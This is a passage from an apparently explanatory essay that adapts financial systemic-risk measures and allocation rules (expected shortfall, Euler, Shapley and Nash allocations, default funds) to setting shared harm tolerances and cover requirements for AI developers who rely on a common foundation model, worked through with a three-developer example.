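| Expected shortfall, worst 3% | 63.3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 292 | 7,482 |

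If only total harm above 80 units counts, the separate failures no longer register and only the shared fault does. That could suit a regulator that is content to leave single failures to ordinary insurance and liability law. But the expected shortfall is now 6.7, below the tolerated 10, so the system would pass with no cover even though the fault is as bad as before. This happens because the regulator has applied a tolerance meant for one scale to another. It should choose the function before the tolerance.

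The exponential penalty has a different weakness. If only A is critical, the shared fault scores only 10% more than A's failure alone, because the penalty applies to A's loss and not to the developers failing together. If all three are critical, their losses add up inside the exponent and the shared fault scores 55 times as much. The results also depend heavily on γ. At γ = 0.05, a 60-unit failure at "critical" A would score 19, less than a 30-unit failure at non-critical B. A regulator would probably struggle to defend any particular value of γ to the companies that have to pay.

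### When one firm's loss passes to another

The remaining type of function comes from a model of bank debts that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001. A bank that suffers a loss pays its creditors less, the creditors then pay their own creditors less, and so on. In a simple version, each firm's shortfall *y* is its own loss plus its share of everyone else's shortfall:

**y<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> Π<sub>ji</sub> y<sub>j</sub>**

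Π<sub>ji</sub> is the fraction of firm *j*'s obligations that it owes to firm *i*, and Λ is the sum of all the shortfalls. Suppose A loses 60 units and owes a quarter of its obligations to B, while B owes half of its own to C. The shortfalls are 60 at A, 15 at B and 7.5 at C, so Λ is 82.5. Overbeck and Schindler describe a fuller version in which the regulator can also inject money, and each unit injected counts as more than one unit of cost. If each unit counts as 1.2, covering A's loss at once minimizes the total cost, reducing it to 72.

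The 82.5 overstates harm to third parties because the function counts the same missing money again each time it passes from one firm to another. If the three firms' other creditors are all outsiders, those outsiders lose 45 units through A, 7.5 through B and 7.5 through C, or 60 in total. In AI contagion, the downstream harm is mostly new. When A's software fails and B's product fails with it, B's customers suffer harm in addition to the harm A's customers suffer. A regulator could reuse the formula by reading Π as the amount of new harm downstream per unit of harm upstream, but it would then have to estimate those amounts from the map of which products call one another.

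Without such links, the formula reduces to the sum of losses only. That sum seems the best default for AI harm, with a threshold on the total if other rules already deal with single failures, and a contagion term where the map shows a real dependency. It also fits Ararat and Feinstein's interpretation of an aggregation function as the impact of a shock on society at a given level of capital.

### Tolerating a probability or an average

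In the running example, the tolerance is an expected shortfall of 10 units. Many people would find a probability limit more natural, for example that total harm may exceed 80 units in at most 1% of years. The example only just meets that limit.

It would still meet the limit if the shared fault caused 10,000 units of harm instead of 100. The system's value-at-risk at the 3% level would also be unchanged at 10, while its expected shortfall would rise from 63.3 to 3,363. Such limits are poorly suited to shared faults because these faults are rare and cause many losses at once. A developer could even comply by making its failures rarer and much larger.

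The best argument for probability limits is that nobody can estimate the average size of the worst cases. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot yet list the large-scale harms to which they would assign probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Until such estimates exist, a regulator could set several probability limits that are stricter for larger harms. For example, it could allow harm above 80 units in at most 1% of years and harm above 800 units in at most 0.1%. This is cruder than expected shortfall, but it would stop a developer from making its failures much larger without making them much rarer.

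### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Older industries have set tolerated levels of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply to each flight-hour and each plant, which is reasonable as long as planes and plants seldom fail together.

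For AI, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly settled an acceptable failure rate for high-risk systems, and argues that engineers cannot settle it for them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says governments should set acceptable levels of severity for society. Companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of model skill that trigger extra safeguards. Many of these are qualitative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, a term that identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

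*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk from AI that society will accept, and argues that regulators should set it through a democratic process. One of its numerical examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Another, which the paper calls fictional, keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

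It is unclear whether such limits cover one developer or all of them. The paper defines the tolerance for society as a whole but treats it as a "budget" that developers divide among the capabilities they want to build, without explaining how to divide it among developers. If ten developers each used the full 10% and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 65% a year. With the 1% limit, the chance of at least one $500 million loss would be 9.6%. *CENTRY* (2026) also proposes a risk budget and divides it among the data, hardware and models of a single system.

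*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closer to a common rule by proposing quantitative limits that would let auditors compare companies directly. Its limits for misuse are based on expected harm, though it finds too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. But applying the same limit to every company does not limit their combined harm. Expected harm also does not reflect a shared point of failure, because it is the same whether the developers always fail together or never do.

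The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit that covers all developers together. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Extinction can happen only once, so they have to share that allowance.

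Existing rules and company policies mostly apply to each developer separately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has each signatory set its own measurable thresholds for acceptable "systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses that term for catastrophic risks and for the systemic risks defined in EU law, rather than in the finance sense, and the assessments it describes cover OpenAI's own models. A company can therefore complete a systemic risk assessment without considering whether its competitors would fail on the same day.

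Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline, and that the baseline is sometimes a rival's model. If every developer adds only a little risk to what its rivals have already released, the total can keep rising without anyone crossing a threshold.

### Ten developers with the same allowance

Suppose a regulator allows each of ten developers a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten developers always fail together, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000, but the harm is ten times as large. The table measures harm in units of one developer's catastrophe.

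| | Independent failures | Failures that coincide fully |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of any catastrophe | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Usual size | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.01% | About 1 | 10 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 3% | 0.033 | 0.033 |

A regulator who limits the chance of any catastrophe would conclude that the second market is ten times safer and have a reason to push all ten developers onto one model. A regulator who limits expected harm would see no difference between the two. Expected shortfall reveals the larger event only if the tail is narrow enough. The worst 3% of cases include every catastrophe in either market, so their average harm is the same in both. A 3% tail is reasonable for the running example, where the shared fault has a 1% chance, but far too wide for a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

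To keep the chance of any catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 in the independent market, the regulator would have to cut each developer's allowance to about 1 in 100,000. In practice, the regulator will not know which market it is regulating. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this. Without that assumption, a model with ten parameters would need estimates of 45 pairwise correlations.

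### Harms with no common unit

The running example measures harm in units that money could compensate, but a real fault in a shared model might kill hospital patients, leak private records and cost businesses money all at once. People disagree about how many leaked records are as bad as one death, and many would reject the question. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, and that damage to fundamental rights is difficult to express in the terms of risk management at all.

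The regulator can avoid the exchange rate by setting a separate limit for each harm. It would add up deaths, leaked records and financial losses separately across developers, and accept the system only if each total is within its limit. The EU code already requires a threshold for each identified risk. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) similarly sorts its proposed duties for developers by category of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. If even the severity of a single harm is hard to measure, the regulator can describe a scenario in words and limit its probability, as in the infrastructure example above.

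Only the limit on money leads directly to a capital requirement. Biagini and colleagues point out that when the aggregated harm is not cash, the result is a general level of risk. If the figure for deaths is too high, the system is unacceptable and no payment into a fund would make it acceptable, so the regulator has to require safeguards.

Separate limits do not remove every comparison between harms. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft bill from Anthropic would set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Treating those two outcomes as equally serious equates one death or serious injury with $20 million in damage. A regulator could choose each number on its own merits, but critics will still calculate that ratio.

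A more serious problem is that separate limits ignore whether different harms occur together, just as firm-by-firm limits ignore whether firms fail together. Suppose the limits on deaths, leaked records and financial losses each allow a 1% yearly chance of a breach. The system passes all three tests whether the breaches happen in different years or one shared fault causes them all at once. To distinguish these cases, the regulator can also limit the chance that two or more kinds of harm exceed their limits in the same year. This only requires counting breaches, so the regulator still needs no exchange rate between kinds of harm.

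## Aggregating first: one system-wide requirement, then a split

Once the regulator has chosen an aggregation function and a tolerated level of harm, it can calculate the total that aggregate-then-allocate requires. Those choices don't determine how to split the total among developers, and several ways of splitting it are defensible.

### What the axioms require

Chen and colleagues start from a table like the one in the running example, which lists each firm's loss in each scenario. They ask what conditions a single number for the whole table's risk should satisfy.

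Most of their conditions carry over from single firms. If every loss in one table is at least as large as the matching loss in another, the first table is at least as risky. Doubling every loss doubles the risk (*positive homogeneity*). A certain loss of one unit at each of *n* firms has a risk of *n*, which only sets the scale. Two further conditions reward diversification. Under the first, a half-and-half mixture of two tables is no riskier than the average of their risks. The second, which Chen and colleagues introduce, applies when a regulator doesn't know which of two tables it faces. Replacing the two possible harms in each scenario with their average must not increase the risk.

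The most important condition is preference consistency, which has no counterpart among the usual conditions for single firms. A regulator can rank two patterns of loss, such as "A loses 60" and "B loses 30 and C loses 10", by which would be worse if it were certain to happen. Preference consistency requires that if one table has the worse pattern in every scenario, it is the riskier table overall. A regulator would violate this condition if it treated a failure at C as worse than a slightly larger failure at B, but only in election years. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland, 2015) allows the aggregation function to vary with circumstances, which would accommodate such a regulator.

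Adding up stand-alone assessments also violates the condition. In the running example, the four harmful events cause total harms of 100, 60, 30 and 10. Suppose A caused all of that harm. The total in each event would not change, so a regulator that adds harms should assign the same risk. But the stand-alone expected shortfalls add up to 66.7 in the original example and 63.3 in this one.

### Why the measure has two parts

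Chen and colleagues prove that a measure meets all these conditions exactly when it has the form

**ρ(X) = ρ<sub>0</sub>(Λ(X))**

where Λ is an aggregation function and ρ<sub>0</sub> is a risk measure for a single firm. The proof is short. Define Λ(x) as the risk of a table in which pattern x occurs in every scenario. This turns any table into a list of totals, one per scenario. Then define ρ<sub>0</sub> of that list as the risk of the original table. The definition makes sense only if two tables with the same list always have the same risk. Preference consistency guarantees this, because each table is then at least as bad as the other in every scenario. The remaining properties of Λ and ρ<sub>0</sub> follow from those of ρ.

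The theorem gives the regulator a structure for the risk measure but does not rule out poor choices within it. Chen and colleagues show that value-at-risk splits in the same way without the convexity conditions, and Hoffmann and colleagues prove a similar result under weaker assumptions. A measure can therefore have the right structure and still penalise diversification.

### The requirement for A, B and C

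The worst 3% of cases in the running example are the shared fault, A failing alone, and B failing alone. The expected shortfall of total harm is (100 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 63.3. The regulator tolerates 10, so the system needs 53.3 units of cover.

This figure describes something like a rescue fund. The regulator adds up all the harm before the cover enters the formula, so the result doesn't depend on who pays into the fund or whose victims draw on it. This matches Feinstein and colleagues' interpretation of such measures as bail-out costs.

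| Event | Total harm | Position of a 53.3-unit fund |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the shared model | 100 | 46.7 short |
| A fails alone | 60 | 6.7 short |
| B fails alone | 30 | 23.3 left over |

The average shortage is (46.7 + 6.7 − 23.3) / 3 = 10, as required. However, this average subtracts the 23.3 units left over when B fails, which can't cover the shortage when the shared model fails because the two events happen in different years. If the regulator counts only unpaid harm, the average is 17.8, so it would need a larger fund to bring the average down to 10.

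The credit for leftover money comes from cash additivity. Chen and colleagues left that condition out of their axioms for systems because they wanted to include measures based on the price of deposit insurance. Reducing every future loss by a fixed amount doesn't necessarily reduce that price by the same amount. So a measure can satisfy all their axioms without being an amount of money that a fund could hold.

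The tolerance of 10 also means that the requirement does not satisfy the original axioms. If every harm doubled, the expected shortfall would rise to 126.7 and the requirement to 116.7, more than twice the current 53.3. Kromer, Overbeck and Zilch (2016), in *Systemic risk measures on general measurable spaces*, extend the theory to measures that need not double when losses do. The paper also allows infinitely many scenarios, which a regulator needs if harm can take any value on a continuous scale.

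The regulator will have only a rough idea of how many failures come from the shared model. Suppose each developer still fails with probability 2%. The requirement is 40 if the failures never coincide and 56.7 if they always do. The requirement therefore varies by less than 17 units across the whole range of possible dependence, partly because a 3% tail is wide enough to include many separate failures as well as the shared one.

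The same method can handle losses that aren't measured in money. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the losses are shortages of shared resources, and the aggregation function gives the cost of reducing the activities that use them. That would suit a shortage of computing power at a common supplier. The result would be the cost of the disruption, but a fund of that size would not restore the missing computing power.

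### The Euler rule

The simplest way to split the total is the *Euler rule*, which charges each developer its average loss in the system's worst cases.

| Event in the worst 3% | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the shared model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| A fails alone | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B fails alone | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 20 | 3.3 | 63.3 |
| Scaled to the requirement | 33.7 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 53.3 |

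Chen and colleagues derive the rule from a *shadow price*, which is how much system risk rises when one firm's loss in one scenario rises by a unit. The shadow price is one third in each of the three worst events and zero otherwise. An extra unit of harm from C therefore adds a third of a unit to the expected shortfall if it occurs during a shared fault, but nothing if C fails alone. Multiplying each loss by its shadow price and adding the results gives the averages in the table.

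They also prove that no group of firms is allocated more under this rule than it would be as a separate system. B and C together are allocated 23.3 before scaling, while a system of only B and C would have an expected shortfall of 26.7. But one member can get the entire benefit of being in a larger system. Here, C is allocated 3.3 instead of 6.7, while A and B are allocated exactly their stand-alone figures of 40 and 20 because all their failures fall within the worst 3%.

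Under this rule, a small change in harm can also shift the shares sharply. Suppose C's product grows until its failure causes 29 units of harm, just below B's 30. C's unscaled share is then 9.7 and B's is 20. If C's harm rises to 31, C failing alone replaces B failing alone among the three worst events. C's share jumps to 20.7 and B's falls to 10, although the system total rises by only one unit.

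*Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) gives a more extreme example, using value-at-risk for a system of five large and five small banks. At first, the value-at-risk corresponds to the failure of two large banks, so the large banks carry all of the risk and the small ones none. When the banks become somewhat more dependent on a common factor, it corresponds to the failure of four small banks, so the small banks carry all of the risk and the large ones none. Value-at-risk is especially prone to such reversals because it depends on a single level of loss.

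### Dividing the tolerance

The unscaled Euler shares add up to 63.3, so the regulator still has to decide how to divide the tolerance of 10 among the developers. Overbeck and Schindler treat the division of such a constant as a separate choice. If the regulator divided it equally, each developer's share would fall by 3.3, which would leave C with no obligation.

*Aumann–Shapley allocation* provides an argument for scaling instead. The regulator imagines the system growing from nothing to its full size, with all the developers growing in proportion, and assigns each one what it adds to the requirement along the way. No developer adds anything until the system reaches 15.8% of its full size, because the expected shortfall is below 10 until then. Over the remaining 84.2%, the developers add to the requirement in the ratio 40 to 20 to 3.3. A's share is therefore 84.2% of 40, or 33.7, and the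 other two shares also match the scaled figures in the table.

Fairness here means that developers should use up the tolerance in proportion to their part in the worst cases. Without a tolerance, Aumann–Shapley allocation gives the same result as the Euler rule if the measure is smooth enough to have a single shadow price for each loss. Overbeck and Schindler warn that many reasonable aggregation functions are not smooth. For example, counting only losses creates a kink where a firm's loss is zero, and the shares may then not add up to the total.

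### Shapley allocation

*Shapley allocation* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides what a group has produced among its members. Here, it treats the developers as joining the system one at a time. Each developer's share is the average, over all possible orders, of what it adds to the expected shortfall when it joins.

In the running example, C adds 6.7 if it joins first or second. If it joins last, it adds only 3.3, because A and B together have an expected shortfall of 60 and the full system has 63.3. C joins last in a third of the orders, so it adds 5.6 on average. The same calculation gives 38.9 for A and 18.9 for B. Scaled to the requirement of 53.3, the shares are 32.7 for A, 15.9 for B and 4.7 for C. C's share is about two thirds larger than under the Euler rule because all three developers now share the benefit of diversification equally.

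That equal division reflects the idea of fairness behind Shapley allocation. As Tarashev and colleagues explain, A's presence changes B's obligation by exactly as much as B's presence changes A's. Developers with identical roles have the same obligation, and a developer that adds no risk has none.

The shares are also easy to average when the regulator is unsure of its model of the system. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that A has quietly moved to a different foundation model, in which case A's unscaled share would be 33.3. It can assign A the average of 38.9 and 33.3, or 36.1. The main practical drawback is the amount of calculation, because the regulator needs a figure for every possible group of developers, and twenty developers can form more than a million groups.

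Both rules tend to give large members a disproportionately large share, because large failures are more likely to be among the worst cases. A causes six times as much harm as C, but its share is seven times as large under Shapley allocation and twelve times as large under the Euler rule. Tarashev and colleagues prove under fairly general conditions that if two banks differ only in size, the ratio of their Shapley shares under expected shortfall is at least the ratio of their sizes. In one of their examples, a big bank is about five times the size of a small one and carries 18 times the risk.

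### Who gains by leaving the shared model

The regulator may want the charges to discourage dependence on a single model, and stand-alone requirements cannot do this. Suppose one developer leaves the shared model and still fails with probability 2%, but now never at the same time as another developer. The table gives unscaled figures.

| Who leaves | Expected shortfall of the system | That developer's Euler share | That developer's Shapley share |
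|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.3 → 53.3 | 40 → 40 | 38.9 → 33.3 |
| B | 63.3 → 53.3 | 20 → 10 | 18.9 → 13.3 |
| C | 63.3 → 60 | 3.3 → 0 | 5.6 → 3.3 |

Under the Euler rule, A has no reason to leave the shared model, even though it is the largest user. Its departure reduces the system's risk by 10 units, but B receives the whole reduction because A's own failures are still among the worst cases. Shadow prices give the right incentive for small changes in harm, but moving to another model is a large change. Shapley allocation gives every developer some reward for leaving, though A's is only 5.6 of the 10 units.

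Tarashev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about banks. They recommend the Euler rule for calculating fair premiums for insurance against the system's worst cases, because it measures each bank's expected losses in those cases. For capital requirements meant to reflect each bank's contribution to systemic risk, they recommend Shapley allocation. An AI regulator's purpose seems closer to the second, unless the regulator is running an insurance scheme.

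They also tested setting each bank's capital by its contribution to systemic risk. In a stylised system of banks that differed only in their exposure to a common factor, this approach achieved a given level of systemic risk with less total capital than making every bank equally safe. The system has no contagion between banks, so the result applies most directly to a common exposure such as a shared AI model.

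*Measuring and allocating systemic risk* (2019) gives another allocation rule, which divides the total according to each institution's marginal contribution, with an adjustment for size. It also discusses a cap-and-trade system, in which a regulator would limit total systemic risk and firms could trade their allowances.

### Measures that pick out different firms

Researchers have proposed many measures that rank banks by systemic importance, and the rankings often disagree. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, compared three of the best known:

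- *Marginal expected shortfall* (MES) is a firm's expected loss when the whole market does very badly. It is the Euler rule applied to share prices.
- *SRISK* is the amount of capital a firm would be expected to lack in a crisis, taking its debts and size into account.
- *ΔCoVaR* works in the opposite direction from MES. It compares the value-at-risk of the whole system when one firm is in distress with its value-at-risk when that firm is in its normal state.

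MES and ΔCoVaR disagree even in the running example. The equivalent of MES is the Euler share, which is 40 for A and only 3.3 for C. To calculate C's ΔCoVaR at the 3% level, the regulator compares the system's value-at-risk when C fails with its value-at-risk when C is working. Half of C's failures are shared faults, so the first figure is 100. The second is zero, which makes C's ΔCoVaR 100. The same calculation gives 100 for A and B. C scores as high as they do because its failure is strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the shared model, even though C itself does little harm. The three ΔCoVaR figures add up to 300, so the regulator couldn't use them directly to divide a requirement.

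Benoit and colleagues found that the three measures disagreed similarly in ranking large US financial institutions from 2000 to 2010. On most days, no institution ranked in the top ten on all three. Rankings by MES closely followed how sensitive each firm's share price was to the market, and rankings by SRISK followed the size of its liabilities. ΔCoVaR added little information beyond the firm's own value-at-risk. A single factor explained between 83% and 100% of the variation in the estimates.

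They could not say which measure was right, because nobody can observe a firm's true contribution to systemic risk, even afterwards. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, and because many developers have no traded shares from which to estimate such measures, it would have to rely on information that developers supply. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a later survey, finds that research using confidential data on particular sources of risk tends to produce targeted but complex rules. Measures based on market data cover the whole system but are not directly tied to any particular theory of what goes wrong.

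### Clearing-house default funds

A clearing house's default fund is a close working example of aggregate-then-allocate. Each member first posts *margin*, collateral against its own trades. If a member defaults and its margin and fund contribution don't cover the losses, the clearing house can use some of its own capital and then the other members' contributions.

International standards require every clearing house to be able to survive at least the default of the member that would cause the largest loss in "extreme but plausible" market conditions. A clearing house that is important in several countries, or that handles especially complex products, must be able to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest combined loss. European Union law applies the two-member test to all clearing houses authorised under it, counting the default fund together with certain other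 resources, and requires members to contribute to the fund in proportion to their exposures.

This "cover two" rule fits the theory. The clearing house first applies an aggregation function, adding the two largest losses that defaulting members could cause in each market scenario. It then applies a single-firm risk measure, taking the largest of these totals. Apart from a scaling factor, the aggregation function belongs to a family that Chen and colleagues describe, in which only losses at the worst-hit firms count. The main difference from the running example is that the rule uses no probabilities, so a plausible disaster counts in full however unlikely it is.

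Applied to A, B and C, with no margin, the rule would require a fund of 60 + 30 = 90. Contributions in proportion to potential harm would be 54, 27 and 9. The fund would be far larger than 53.3 but still 10 short if the shared model failed. With ten developers that each cause 10 units of harm, the rule would require a fund of only 20, while a shared fault would cause 100 units of harm. Two is a reasonable guess about how many clearing members might default together, but for AI developers the regulator should count everyone who depends on the same component.

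A clearing house also knows its members' positions and can demand more margin every day. An AI regulator would have much less information about how the potential harm was changing.

### The surcharge on the largest banks

Global systemically important banks must hold extra capital. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, bases the amount on a score covering five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. For each indicator in these categories, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and express the result in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 3% of the total on every indicator scores 300.

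| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The surcharge fits the theory much less closely than a default fund does. Supervisors never calculate a requirement for the system as a whole, so they have no total to divide. The scores are relative, so they would stay the same if every bank doubled in size and complexity, although each bank would hold more capital in money terms because its assets had grown. Each bank's capital is also not available to cover losses at other banks.

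Like the theory, the surcharge assigns more capital to a bank whose failure would do more damage to others. It is more practical because supervisors can calculate it from reported figures without estimating how likely banks are to fail together. An AI regulator could similarly score developers by number of users, use in essential services and availability of substitutes. But these scores would not change if all the developers moved to the same foundation model. The regulator would have to add an indicator for shared dependence and choose its weight without a system-wide calculation to guide that choice.

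A public list of important firms can also unintentionally attract customers to them. Benoit and colleagues quote Douglas Flint, then chairman of HSBC, who regarded the designation as "a label that would attract customers" because such banks would hold more capital and face closer supervision. If customers of AI developers reasoned the same way, the list could increase their dependence on the firms it was meant to make safer.

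## Allocating first: a requirement for each developer, then a test of the whole

When allocating first, the regulator proposes a cover for each developer and revises these covers until the combined harm left unpaid is tolerable. Aggregating first instead produces a total, and most of the argument is then about how to split it.

### The set of acceptable lists

Many different lists will pass this test, and Feinstein and colleagues treat the whole collection of them as the measure of systemic risk:

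**R(X) = all lists m for which Λ(X − m) is acceptable**

In the running example, Λ adds up the harm that each developer's ring-fenced cover does not meet. If u, v and w are the uncovered harm at A, B and C, then A's cover is 60 − u, B's is 30 − v and C's is 10 − w. A fault in the shared model leaves u + v + w unpaid. If one developer fails alone, only its own shortfall goes unpaid.

The worst 3% of cases consist of the shared fault and the two single failures with the largest shortfalls. Adding up the unpaid harm in those three events counts every shortfall twice, except the smallest, which counts once. The average must not exceed 10, so the sum must not exceed 30:

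**2(u + v + w) − (the smallest of u, v and w) ≤ 30**

Every list of covers that meets this condition is acceptable, and adding cover to an acceptable list keeps it acceptable. On the boundary of the set of acceptable lists, one developer's cover can fall only if another's rises. The table shows four lists on this boundary.

| List | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 54 | 24 | 4 | 82 |
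| Lowest total if C needs no cover | 56.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Same percentage of each developer's harm | 50.5 | 25.3 | 8.4 | 84.2 |
| Lowest possible figure for A | 45 | 30 | 10 | 85 |

The totals are close together, so a regulator with a good reason not to use the list with the lowest total can choose another without raising the total much. Excusing C entirely, for example, adds only 1.3 units.

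Such trades have limits. A's cover can't go below 45, even if B and C cover all of their own harm, because A's failures alone would then use up the whole tolerance. Feinstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 100 firms in two equal groups. When the aggregation function ignored profits, each group's capital had a minimum below which no amount of extra capital in the other group could compensate.

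The regulator could publish the whole set and let the developers choose any list in it, but then each developer's choice would affect what the others may do. Suppose B and C hold 30 and 10, so A needs only 45. If B then cuts its cover to 24, A has to raise its own to 51, although nothing about A has changed. Feinstein and colleagues therefore suggest picking one point on the boundary and making each figure in it that developer's minimum. Each developer can then decide for itself whether to hold more. This is stricter than necessary, since it rules out other acceptable lists. If the minimums are 54, 24 and 4, A is in breach if it holds 50.5, even if B and C hold enough extra to make the system acceptable.

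### The cheapest acceptable list

The obvious point to pick is the one with the lowest total. A unit of uncovered harm normally counts twice in the condition above, once in the shared fault and once when that developer fails alone. At the developer with the smallest shortfall it counts only once, because that developer's lone failure falls outside the worst 3%. Leaving more harm uncovered at that developer is therefore the best way to lower the total, until its shortfall matches the others. The total is lowest when all three shortfalls are equal. If each is *s*, the condition becomes 6*s* − *s* ≤ 30, so *s* is 6.

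The covers are then 54, 24 and 4, or 82 in total. A fault in the shared model leaves 18 units unpaid, and a developer failing alone leaves 6, so the expected shortfall is (18 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 10.

Armenti and colleagues make the same choice, first finding the acceptable allocations and then minimising the sum. One calculation therefore gives both the total requirement and each firm's share, so the regulator doesn't have to decide separately whether to use Euler or Shapley shares. Ben Hammouda and Nguyen (2026), in *Single- and Multi-Level Fourier-RQMC Methods for Multivariate Shortfall Risk*, restate the condition that identifies the solution in that model. At the allocation with the smallest total, one more unit of cover reduces the expected penalty for losses by the same amount at every firm. If it reduced the penalty more at A than at B, the regulator could move some cover from B to A and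 lower the total.

This split is based on cost and doesn't account for fairness. A's cover pays for 90% of the harm when A fails, but C's pays for only 40% when C fails. People harmed by C, the smallest developer, get the least protection because the 6 units left uncovered are a larger share of C's harm than of A's. A regulator that cares about individual victims might prefer to cover the same percentage of harm for every developer, which would cost 84.2.

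The regulator can also weight developers' cover differently. Feinstein and colleagues set a price for a unit of capital at each firm and minimise the total cost at those prices. They prove that, under mild conditions, every efficient rule of the kind they study amounts to minimising such a cost for some set of prices. In the example, the cheapest solution requires no cover from C once a unit costs C over a third more than it costs A and B. That could easily happen, because a small developer may pay more for insurance.

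A test of the whole system may still not account for shared failures. Biagini and colleagues point out that if the regulator adds up unpaid losses and limits only their average, the covers depend only on each firm's own risk. In the running example, the average unpaid harm is 2% of u + v + w however often the developers fail together. Limiting expected shortfall instead of the average avoids this. Armenti and colleagues solve the problem by changing the loss function, adding a penalty on the firms' combined loss to the penalties on their individual losses. One of Ben Hammouda and Nguyen's functions multiplies the losses of each pair of firms, so the product is zero unless both lose money at once.

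### Nash allocations

A least-cost rule can also produce odd results for individual firms. Ararat and Feinstein calculated requirements for 87 European banks, using data from a 2011 stress test and assuming that each bank lost 10% of its exposures. Under the least-cost rule, a few banks could "freeload", with large negative requirements that other banks had to offset. Their alternative treated the banks much more similarly and cost only €4.7 million more in total, out of about €728 billion.

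Their alternative is a *Nash allocation*, named after the game theorist John Nash. The regulator first splits the test for the whole system into one test for each firm. Each firm then lowers its own requirement as far as its test allows, taking the other firms' capital as given. The allocation is a list of requirements, one for each firm, at which no firm can lower its own any further by itself.

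In the running example, the regulator could give each developer a third of the tolerance, capping the expected shortfall of its unpaid harm at 3.3. Each developer fails with probability 2%, so it can leave 5 units uncovered (5 × 2% / 3% ≈ 3.3). The covers are then 55, 25 and 5, which total 85. The system's expected shortfall is (15 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 8.3, somewhat below the tolerance. The total cover is 3 units more than the minimum, but each developer can check that it complies without knowing anything about the others.

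But that independence is also a serious weakness here. A's figure would still be 55 if A moved to a different model with the same 2% chance of failure, so the rule rewards leaving the shared model no more than stand-alone requirements do. Firms in this game have something to bargain over only when one firm's capital protects another, as when a bank with more money can repay more of what it owes to other banks. A shared fault without contagion creates no such protection between developers.

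Where there is contagion, the solution depends on how much firms benefit from each other's capital. Suppose that a unit of capital at another firm never helps a firm more than *L* units of its own would. Ararat and Feinstein prove that a Nash allocation exists whenever *L* is below 1, and that there is only one if

**L < 1 / (N − 1)**

where *N* is the number of firms. Two firms always meet the condition for uniqueness. Three firms meet it if *L* is below a half, and twenty only if *L* is below about 5%.

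The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper reports no example of multiple solutions in its standard model of bank debts, but it constructs one with three firms and a different way of splitting the test. At one extreme, the first two firms hold 1 unit each and the third holds nothing. At the other, the third holds 1.33 and the first two hold nothing. Every mixture of the two is also a solution, so the regulator has to decide how much each firm holds.

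Splitting the test also requires some care, because firms that each pass can fail together. Ararat and Feinstein give an example with two firms that face the same shock, each of which gains 2 or loses 0.5 with equal probability. The regulator scores a position as 1 minus the average of e<sup>−gain</sup> and accepts any score of zero or more. Each firm scores 0.108 and passes. Together they gain 4 or lose 1, so the pair scores −0.368 and fails. The exponential score penalises a loss of 1 more than twice as heavily as a loss of 0.5. If the two shocks were independent, the pair would score about 0.204 and pass.

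The paper proves that this can't happen with a *coherent* risk measure, meaning one that rewards diversification and doubles when every loss doubles. Expected shortfall is coherent, but the regulator can recreate the problem by giving every developer the full tolerance of 10. A and B could then each leave 15 units uncovered, and C would need no cover. All three would pass their own tests with covers of 45, 15 and 0, but the system's expected shortfall would be 23.3. The individual tests protect the system only if the developers' tolerances add up to no more than 10.

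### Fixing the total now and paying out later

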